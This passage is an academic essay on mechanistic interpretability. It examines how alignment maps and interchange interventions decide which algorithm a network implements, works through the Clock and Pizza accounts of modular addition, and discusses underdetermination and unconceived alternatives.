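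Suppose we align B1 with D1 in the obvious way and test many random inputs. In half of the trials, the source and base inputs have different values of B1, so M's output flips but M*'s doesn't. In the other half, neither output changes. The IIA is therefore 50 percent, and we would conclude, it seems rightly, that M* doesn't implement M.

But another map uses D1 as B1 and sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 if they differ. This recovers the true B2 on every input, because D1 describes the first pair and D2 encodes whether the two pairs are alike, so together they determine the second. The map is also one-to-one, so we can invert it.

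To set B1 to 0 through this map on (1,1,0,0), we translate D1 = 1 and D2 = 1 into B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, change B1 to 0, and translate back. B1 = 0 and B2 = 1 correspond to D2 = 0. The output copies D2, so it flips, as it does in M.

| On input (1,1,0,0) | Intermediate values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| M, left alone | B1 = 1, B2 = 1 | 1 |
| M, B1 set to 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 1 | 0 |
| M*, left alone | D1 = 1, D2 = 1 | 1 |
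| M*, D1 set to 0 | D1 = 0, D2 = 1 | 1 |
| M*, B1 set to 0 through the map | D1 = 0, D2 = 0 | 0 |

The same holds for every input and every intervention, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is now 100 percent. If the definition of implementation permits this map, M* implements M.

Most people will feel that something has gone wrong, because the map supplies a comparison that M* lacks. M ends by comparing B1 with B2. M* doesn't make this comparison, but translating B1 and B2 back into D2 requires it. In the terms that Geiger and colleagues use, setting B1 to 0 corresponds to setting D1 to 0 in M* and giving D2 a new rule, which returns 1 when A3 and A4 differ. The intervention therefore adds part of M to M*, which explains why M* then behaves like M.

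### A proof that any algorithm fits

One might hope that such maps exist only for toy circuits. Sutter and colleagues prove that they exist very widely. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Each layer keeps different inputs distinct, so that no information about the input is lost on the way.
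3. At every layer, for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose that output, with no tie.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. There is a separate unit for each of its variables, in the right order, and at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that performs the task has an alignment map with an IIA of 100 percent. The theorem restricts interventions to values that can arise from actual inputs, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind, which is how researchers usually work. It implies that an adding network that meets the assumptions implements carrying, rounding and every other method of addition small enough to fit in the network. It doesn't imply that an adding network multiplies, because the algorithm has to compute the same function as the network.

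The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many lists of activations can arise at a layer, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every list its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole list, and through it the input, like a serial number. If one coordinate is assigned to the carry, we can look up its value to find what the carry should be.

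Now suppose an intervention overwrites this coordinate with one from a different run. This produces a mixture of two serial numbers, which never arises in that layer without an intervention there. The map isn't yet defined for such mixtures, so we can choose which activations each one turns back into. We work out what the algorithm would output under the intervention and pick activations that make the rest of the network produce the same output. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist. Tiny changes to them don't affect the output, so there are uncountably many, and we never run out. The leftover unit preserves the serial number, so we can handle later layers the same way. Finally, we extend the map to all remaining activations while keeping it one-to-one.

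The proof uses Putnam's trick. Putnam grouped the rock's states after seeing which ones he needed, and the proof assigns a meaning to each mixture after running the algorithm. Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals rules out Putnam's grouping but not this map, which gives the right result under every intervention the theorem allows. One could still fairly object that the coordinates aren't separate parts of the network, since each contains all the information about the input, but a strict demand for physically separate parts would also exclude the network that needed only a rotation.

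The theorem's assumptions are idealised. ReLU units can map different inputs to the same activations, although Sutter and colleagues found no such collisions in the small networks they tested. They also prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep inputs distinct before training if activations can be any real number. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the supply of unused activations is finite. I don't expect this to rescue the unrestricted definition, since a large layer still has an enormous number of possible states, but the theorem doesn't cover finite precision.

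### Maps found by training

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train three kinds of map. The simplest assigned whole units to variables, the linear maps could rotate or reflect a layer's activations, and the non-linear maps were neural networks that could be run backwards.

They began with small networks trained on the task with two pairs, in which each object was a list of four numbers. These networks answered more than 99 percent of cases correctly. With linear maps, the fit to M was good in the early layers and fell substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of B1 and B2 therefore depended on the type of map, although a researcher would normally take the drop with linear maps as a finding about where the network holds them. The most complex maps reached an IIA of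 over 80 percent even in an untrained network with random weights.

They also tested an algorithm that computes only B1 and then gets the answer in one step. It fit about as well as M did, but it isn't a real rival. It is M with B2 left out, so a network that implements M also implements it.

Another algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer directly from the copy and the other three objects. This is a more serious alternative account of what a layer contains, but training failed here, and the IIA stayed around chance level (50 percent) with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, since the first object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that such maps are strikingly difficult to find. They are right about this algorithm, but the results for language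 models look quite different.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task.

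When the maps were non-linear, the algorithm fit randomly initialised models of every size with an IIA of 100 percent. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because these models can't do the task and so violate its fifth assumption. A random model contains no method for identifying indirect objects, so the ability to pick the right name must have come from the map. The model only had to preserve information about the text and respond to changes in its activations.

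The results over the course of training are more encouraging for simple maps. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers fit the model almost perfectly from the start, so we could not tell from its IIA when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. We would hope to see this if linear maps detect something the model has learned.

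Even so, linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model had accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the pattern as support for linear encoding, but admit that they can't justify this formally. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Simple maps may miss variables that a network encodes in a complicated way, but complex maps can find variables that aren't there, and there is no accepted principle for deciding how complex a map should be. The same difficulty arose some years earlier with probes, because a powerful probe can also learn a task instead of reading out what the network has already computed.

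### Which maps should count

The simplest response is to permit only linear maps, which does exclude M*. Suppose D1 and D2 are two units in a layer, and the output is 1 when D2 is above one half. After any linear map, D2 is the sum of a part that depends on the B1 coordinate and a part that depends on the B2 coordinate. To behave like M, D2 must be above one half when B1 and B2 agree (both 0 or both 1) and not when they differ. But the two agreeing cases add up the same four parts as the two differing cases, so their totals are equal. D2 therefore can't be above one half in both agreeing cases and in neither differing case, so a linear map can't add the comparison of B1 and B2 that M* lacks.

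A positive reason to favour linear maps is that units work with weighted sums, so later layers can easily read anything encoded linearly. This comes close to Egan's condition about use. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

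That record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools. Geiger and colleagues describe counterexamples in smaller recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and were trained to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of a pattern of activations encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the list. If implementation required a linear map, we would have to deny that these networks store the symbols in order, although that is apparently how they do the task. Interventions on linear parts of the activations can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which such an intervention altered behaviour through a parallel pathway, without controlling the variable that researchers thought they were changing, though others dispute how general this problem is.

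I think we should treat linearity as an empirical assumption about a given network. It is often a good assumption, but implementing an algorithm doesn't require linearity.

Another response is to require independent grounds for thinking that the network's states represent the right things. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". If we already knew that some state of M* meant "the last two objects match", we could ask whether the circuit computes with that state, and we wouldn't be free to invent a map. Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and it can misrepresent the property.

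We can often say what a network's inputs and outputs represent, but our only evidence of what a middle layer represents is usually what causes its activations and what they cause in turn. The alignment map was supposed to identify that same causal role, so this evidence isn't independent of the map.

The requirement that a state can be wrong creates another problem. Suppose a network behaves like M except on one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. We could say that it runs M and misrepresents this pair, but a version of M with that exception written in fits the network perfectly, and if the network runs that version, it makes no internal mistake. To call it an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less accurately, presumably because it's simpler or explains more. The facts about representation then depend partly on which explanation is best, so they can't serve as a neutral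 starting point for finding it.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the unrestricted definition and its consequence that a network can implement any number of algorithms at once, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. They defend the definition by pointing out that even an odd map gives perfect control. We can use it to intervene on the network to get whatever result the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable without disturbing the others.

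I think this defence is weak. I can make a clock show any time by moving its hands, but I learn nothing from that about how it keeps time. The thin definition also makes claims about specific algorithms less informative. If a network that adds thereby implements every method of addition that fits inside it, saying that it implements carrying adds hardly anything to saying that it adds. Carrying and rounding would no longer be rivals, since both claims would be true. Researchers who infer that a network implements carrying must mean something stronger, and they should say which maps they allow.

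The second half of Geiger and colleagues' proposal is useful, though. They argue that we almost never want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. We want to know what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and the tasks we care about rarely have sharp boundaries. A good explanatory map should therefore still work for new inputs. If a child uses M to solve the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve it with arrows too.

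This condition rules out some of the suspicious maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas the algorithm is supposed to work for any name. The condition can also rule out M*. Suppose M* adds up its inputs and checks for an even total, and we introduce a third shape, coded as 2. On the input (0,2,1,1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the right answer is 0. But the total is 4, so M* answers 1. The map compares D1 = 0 with D2 = 1 and wrongly indicates that the last two shapes differ, so the alignment fails even before any intervention.

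Some evidence suggests that maps of the right kind help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to find variables inside language models, then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers. Changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira shouldn't matter, but a model may fail to treat the new question as the same kind of problem. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used, and the variables helped predict whether they would answer correctly in cases where other methods could struggle.

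This supports using linear maps for prediction, but another algorithm might have predicted equally well. Generalisation doesn't always separate M from M* either. A version of M* that recognised new shapes correctly but still computed the answer in one step would pass every test on new inputs under the same clever map. Only a restriction on the map, such as linearity, would rule it out.

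## A worked case: networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, where p = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks trained on this task have become a standard test case in interpretability. In 2023 one group claimed to have worked out the whole algorithm such a network uses. Since then other researchers have proposed a rival algorithm, explained a step that both accounts had skipped, and denied that the original algorithm occurs at all.

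### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and gives every number from 0 to 112 a score, called a logit. Its answer is the number with the highest logit. The training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network first memorised these and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Memorisation can't explain the accuracy on unseen sums, so the network must have some method of adding.

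The proposed method, which later acquired the name "Clock", treats numbers as angles:

1. Place a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb. The network's embedding (the list of numbers it holds for each input token) contains the cosine and sine of each angle. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once. With k = 2 they go round twice.
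2. Add the angles, using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do the same at a few other frequencies and add up the scores.

The logit for c is therefore proportional to the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. At a single frequency, the highest value for a wrong answer is cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The wrong answers with the highest values differ between frequencies, so the sum separates the right answer from the wrong ones much better than any one frequency does.

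Much of the evidence comes from the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. An arbitrary embedding would contain a little of all 56 possible frequencies. This network's embedding contained only six with any strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes similar periodic patterns in 28 neurons involved in addition in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

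Nanda and colleagues also examined the weights, because periodicity alone doesn't show what the network does with the waves. After attention, the activations pass through an MLP layer of 512 ReLU units, and a final set of weights then turns them into logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, captured nearly all of those final weights. Along these directions, the activations matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the intermediate values that the Clock requires, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. Because the directions come from the network's own output weights, the network uses what they encode, and the analysis involved no flexible alignment map that could have done the addition itself.

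Interventions supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 percent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The Clock formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

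This is very good evidence that the network uses angles and produces logits close to the Clock's, but much weaker evidence about how it adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues attributed the addition to the attention and MLP layers jointly, and showed its inputs and outputs, so a different way of computing the same outputs from the same inputs would have passed most of their tests.

### The Pizza

Such an alternative soon appeared. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with p = 59. In an ordinary transformer the attention weights depend on the input, so attention can multiply one quantity by another, and on their version of the Clock this is how the network adds the angles. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, which just combines the two embeddings in equal shares. It too arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task.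 They argued that it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. Its coordinates are cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)].
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × [cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))].
4. Score each candidate c against the result, as in the Clock.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives 6, which is 1 + 5. The midpoint between 10 and 2 lies in the direction of 12, although half of 10 + 2 is 6. Doubling removes the difference, because 12 doubles to 24 and 6 doubles to 12, which are the same place on the clock.

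The network can double the angle without multiplying a by b, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any angle t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The Pizza algorithm therefore suits a network that can't multiply through attention.

The method has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. A midpoint at the centre has no direction, so the method can't tell the two pairs apart, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

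### Telling the two apart

The Pizza's logits carry an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For the right answer, the Clock predicts the same logit whatever the difference between a and b, and the Pizza predicts that the logit shrinks as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with w = 2π/59 a difference of 29 comes close:

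| a − b | Extra factor | Lead over the best wrong answer, Clock | Lead over the best wrong answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.0057 | 0.0040 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

A lead of 0.00015 is so small that minor imperfections in the network will often reverse it. If the network implements the Pizza, it should therefore make mistakes on specific sums.

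Trained networks use several circles, which masks these mistakes. In the constant-attention network, the three main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. When a and b differ by 26, the extra factors at these frequencies are about 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the first circle fails but the other two still work. To expose the mistakes, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if it implements the Pizza, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

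For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained just over 99 percent of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. The two formulas give similar logits. The average of |cos x| is 2/π and the average of cos² x is 1/2, so if a network's logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula would still explain (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or about 81 percent, of their variance. A good fit for the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock algorithm until someone has also tested the Pizza formula.

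Zhong and colleagues also proposed two measures for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in a's embedding and to a small change in b's. It is 100 percent if the responses are always identical, as they should be in the Pizza because it uses only the midpoint. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the logits for right answers vary among sums with the same a − b, relative to how much they vary overall. A low value is evidence for the Pizza.

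| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first row supports the Pizza less than it seems to. Constant attention first combines the two embeddings in equal shares, so nearly any algorithm in that network would have symmetric gradients. The result rules out the Clock but doesn't distinguish the Pizza from other methods that start from a sum. The dependence on a − b is better evidence because the architecture doesn't force it as obviously.

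They then trained many networks with attention between constant and fully trainable. As the trainable share increased, both measures switched fairly abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may be hybrids that use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the other networks, the embeddings of the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and they left the algorithms of these networks largely unexplained. So even for this simple task, choosing between Clock and Pizza would leave out other possible algorithms.

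### How the network doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP layer on every input, which shows that the layer doubles angles but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained the step for constant-attention networks. Each neuron in the layer mostly handles one frequency and has a phase φ, which determines the angles it responds to. Apart from factors that don't affect the argument, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and it contributes to the logit for c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase in the output is twice the phase in the input, and the phases of different neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

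∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

This is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. In the main network they studied, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent, and they also used the account to prove a limit on the error without trying every input. The explanation was typical of the 151 networks they trained, but it did not fit all of them. In 100 of the networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at all the main frequencies.

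These findings are consistent with the Pizza, and they explain how the neurons carry out a step that researchers had only observed. But Yip and colleagues also found a result that the Pizza didn't predict. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the full network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 percent, even though the network had constant attention.

The explanation is that most neurons also respond slightly to a secondary frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term to the logits proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the new term raises the right answer's logit in exactly the cases where the Pizza is weak. If the term has a weight of 0.42, the combined factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, and the Clock formula explains about 99 percent of the variance.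 A Pizza with this correction would be almost indistinguishable from a Clock by its logits.

This weakens one part of the original case for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues reported that the Clock formula explained 95 percent of the variance in their network's logits, but the formula explains even more of the variance in a network that can't multiply through attention. Their other evidence that the network computes cos(w(a+b)) isn't affected, because the Pizza also computes it, up to a factor.

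It also raises the question of what counts as a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues proved that the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) appears in any symmetric combination of the cosines and sines of the two angles, so they treated the factor in the logits, rather than the circuit that produces it, as the Pizza's defining feature. Yip's network looks more like a Clock by that standard, although the steps it takes are those of a Pizza with a correction. The low distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues measured doesn't settle this, because it shows what the variation in the right answers' logits depends on, not how large that variation is.

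### A remainder theorem for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and finding the number that fits both results. Numbers that share a remainder, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on for division by 7, form a coset, and the answer is the number that the coset for 7 and the coset for 13 have in common.

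A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 17, for example, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. The numbers nearest to 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron with this frequency is active on a run of neighbours. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the groupings together single out the answer.

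McCracken and colleagues allow that networks could use different circuits to implement their algorithm. They liken it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which a programmer can write using either a queue or a linked list. Their theory thus describes the Clock and the Pizza at a more abstract level and could be true of both.

The new description seems to add little. They prove that neurons are active on approximate cosets, but this follows from assuming that neurons respond in cosine waves, since any cosine is positive along a continuous stretch of its circle. They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. When the modulus is a million,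 twelve are enough. The networks they trained also showed logarithmic growth. But the theorem applies to any method that adds up cosines, so we would expect the same growth if the networks were running several Clocks.

Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which does have factors, gave a more distinctive result. They favoured frequencies that divide 66, which correspond to exact cosets. We would expect this if training tends towards the remainder theorem where it can, and neither the Clock nor the Pizza gives a reason to expect it. But the preference was limited, and networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide 66.

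The fits to individual neurons mattered more for the dispute. In the first layer of every architecture, a neuron's input before the ReLU was close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), a wave in a plus a separate wave in b. If attention had already added the angles, the input would have been a single wave in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had found that products of waves in a and b described most neurons well, but they fitted the activations after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to the sum of two waves creates such products, so their finding is compatible with these fits and doesn't show that attention multiplied anything.

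### Does the Clock occur at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that networks with constant and with trainable attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. Their most direct test used networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, they plotted the joint pre-ReLU state of all the neurons tuned to it, with one point for each pair of inputs. If attention has added the angles, the points should form a ring, because only the direction w(a+b) varies. If it has averaged the embeddings, the points should fill a disc, because the midpoints between points on a circle are spread throughout its interior.

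Both networks produced a disc, including the one Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. This is strong evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles in that network, because the two hypotheses predict visibly different shapes and the researchers didn't have to fit a flexible map.

To test how general this was, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: the two types of transformer, a network that adds the embeddings, and one that keeps them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. Under the averaging account, the two waves in a neuron peak together, so these pairs should lie near a = b. The pairs did lie near a = b in both types of transformer, but were much more scattered in the side-by-side network. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two transformers differed from each other by 0.02 to 0.03,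 and each differed from the side-by-side network by 0.17 to 0.21.

The paper also contains a theorem that rules out the Clock, but this shouldn't count as further evidence, because the theorem assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes the Clock. The argument therefore depends on whether real neurons have this form, and mostly they do.

Some of the paper's other results fit less well with the claim that the two transformers are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, neither this measure nor distance irrelevance always separated the two kinds of transformer. But the distance between their distributions of gradient symmetricity was about 0.78, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. The researchers also found that a few neurons in the transformers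 with trainable attention responded directly to a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. So trainable attention does some of what the Clock requires, but too little to be the main way these networks add.

The paper denies both that attention adds the angles before the MLP layer and that the two architectures use different algorithms. The first claim is about a particular step, and the disc contradicts it, so it seems hard to defend for the network tested. The second depends on what counts as the same algorithm, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a loose standard. They suggest that all four kinds of network carry out one map, from a pair of angles to the angle of their sum, through different intermediate representations. But any method of adding two angles carries out that map, including the Clock. If sharing the map were enough to make two algorithms the same,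 Zhong's Clock and Pizza would have been one algorithm from the start.

### The same dispute for other groups

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and satisfies a few rules. Another group is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) built on the Clock to explain how networks learn group operations in general. As McCracken and colleagues describe this account, the network represents each member of the group as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The Clock is then a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

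Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and concluded that the networks use cosets. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth place, their combination moves the top card to fifth place. With enough facts of this kind, a network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues think this refuted the claim that the matrix method is universal. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed another account, meant to unify the explanations of networks trained on group operations.

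With modular multiplication, by contrast, an algorithm that looked new turned out to be the one networks use for addition, with the numbers in a different order. Earlier work suggested that networks multiply by a different and less interpretable algorithm, because their embeddings contained nearly all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of using the Fourier transform for addition. The version suited to multiplication shows only a few frequencies, and it reveals that the network reduces multiplication to addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 and 6 are the second and third powers of 3. Adding the exponents gives the fifth power, which is 5, and 2 × 6 is also 5 modulo 7.

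### How finely to tell algorithms apart

Whether later work refuted the Clock or only refined it depends on which of several claims one takes "the network uses the Clock" to make:

| Claim about a transformer with trainable attention | Fate |
|---|---|
| It represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies and scores c roughly by cos(w(a+b−c)) | All the later accounts keep it |
| It computes cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) on the way | No later account rejects it |
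| Its attention adds the angles, before the MLP layer | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present strong evidence against it |
| It uses a different algorithm from a transformer with constant attention | True or false depending on which steps count |

Nanda and colleagues mostly defended the first two claims, so their explanation has held up rather well, though it had an important gap that has since been filled. Zhong and colleagues committed themselves to the third claim, and that version of the Clock is now in serious doubt. Their Pizza has held up better, and now appears to describe the main steps in both kinds of transformer, although they proposed it for only one.

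Defining an algorithm by its steps doesn't determine which steps we have to specify. If we specify very few, no explanation that gets the function right can be refuted. For example, "The network turns numbers into angles and finds the angle of their sum" describes the Clock, the Pizza and many methods nobody has thought of. But if we specify what every neuron does, no two networks share an algorithm, and we can't use an explanation of one network to understand another.

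The point at which further detail stops making a difference depends on which behaviour one cares about. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed how the training procedure distributed its corrections among the neurons. The standard procedure spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and the altered one over about 254. Sager and colleagues count these as two circuits for one algorithm, since both networks add by the same periodic computation, at nearly the same accuracy. That seems right for someone who wants to know how the networks add. But the network that used more neurons was more robust when the researchers deleted some at random, and the more concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast. Anyone predicting the effects of damage or retraining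 would have to treat the two networks differently.

The level of detail in the explanations also determines which of them compete. The remainder theorem and the Pizza can both be true of one network, so evidence for the first isn't evidence against the second. The remainder theorem covers more networks because it leaves out more detail, so its wider coverage alone isn't a reason to prefer it. The Clock and the Pizza are rivals only if each includes a claim about how the network combines the angles. When both do, the shape of the points before the ReLU can decide between them, and for the published network it favoured the Pizza.

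## How many explanations pass the same tests

Inference to the best explanation can go wrong even if researchers rank the candidates perfectly. The true explanation may be one nobody has thought of (the problem of the bad lot), or several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well (underdetermination). In networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates, we can get some idea of how serious these problems are.

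### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen set out the bad-lot objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Ranking explanations shows which candidate is best. To infer that this candidate is probably true, we also need to believe that the truth is probably among the candidates, and the ranking is no evidence of that. Suppose a researcher compares carrying with rounding as explanations of how a network adds, but the network actually estimates the rough size of the sum, works out the last digit separately and combines the two. Carrying may explain the evidence much better than rounding and still be false.

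Adding "some other method" to the list guarantees that it contains the truth, but we can't say how well that option fits the evidence, because it makes no definite prediction. Suppose carrying, rounding and "some other method" start out equally probable, and the patching result still has a probability of 90 percent under carrying and 30 percent under rounding. The probability of carrying after the result is then between 41 and 75 percent, depending on how probable the result is under methods that nobody has described.

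A better reply is that researchers use background knowledge to choose plausible candidates, which can make the set a good one. Lipton developed this reply in a 1993 paper. Van Fraassen seemed to allow that scientists rank theories reliably and to doubt only that the truth is among the theories they rank. Lipton answered that scientists use background theories to rank new ones, and would rank them badly if the background theories were mostly false. Scientists accepted those background theories by the same kind of inference, so at least some earlier sets of candidates must have contained something close to the truth. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts the rankings, but van Fraassen could doubt those too.

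Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, used history to argue that background knowledge often isn't enough. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he claimed that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of others that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists came to prefer. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by proposing that every part of a parent's body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the alternative that parents and offspring resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

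Alternative explanations are easier to search for in some subjects than in others. Interpretability researchers know which operations a network can perform and in what order, so they can rule out any algorithm that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers to carry out. They know much less about which of the remaining algorithms training tends to produce. For instance, researchers had not yet conceived of the Pizza algorithm when they first defended the Clock. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody has a systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test.

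### Listing every candidate

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list and check every possible explanation. They asked whether the field's usual criteria are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation can satisfy them. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

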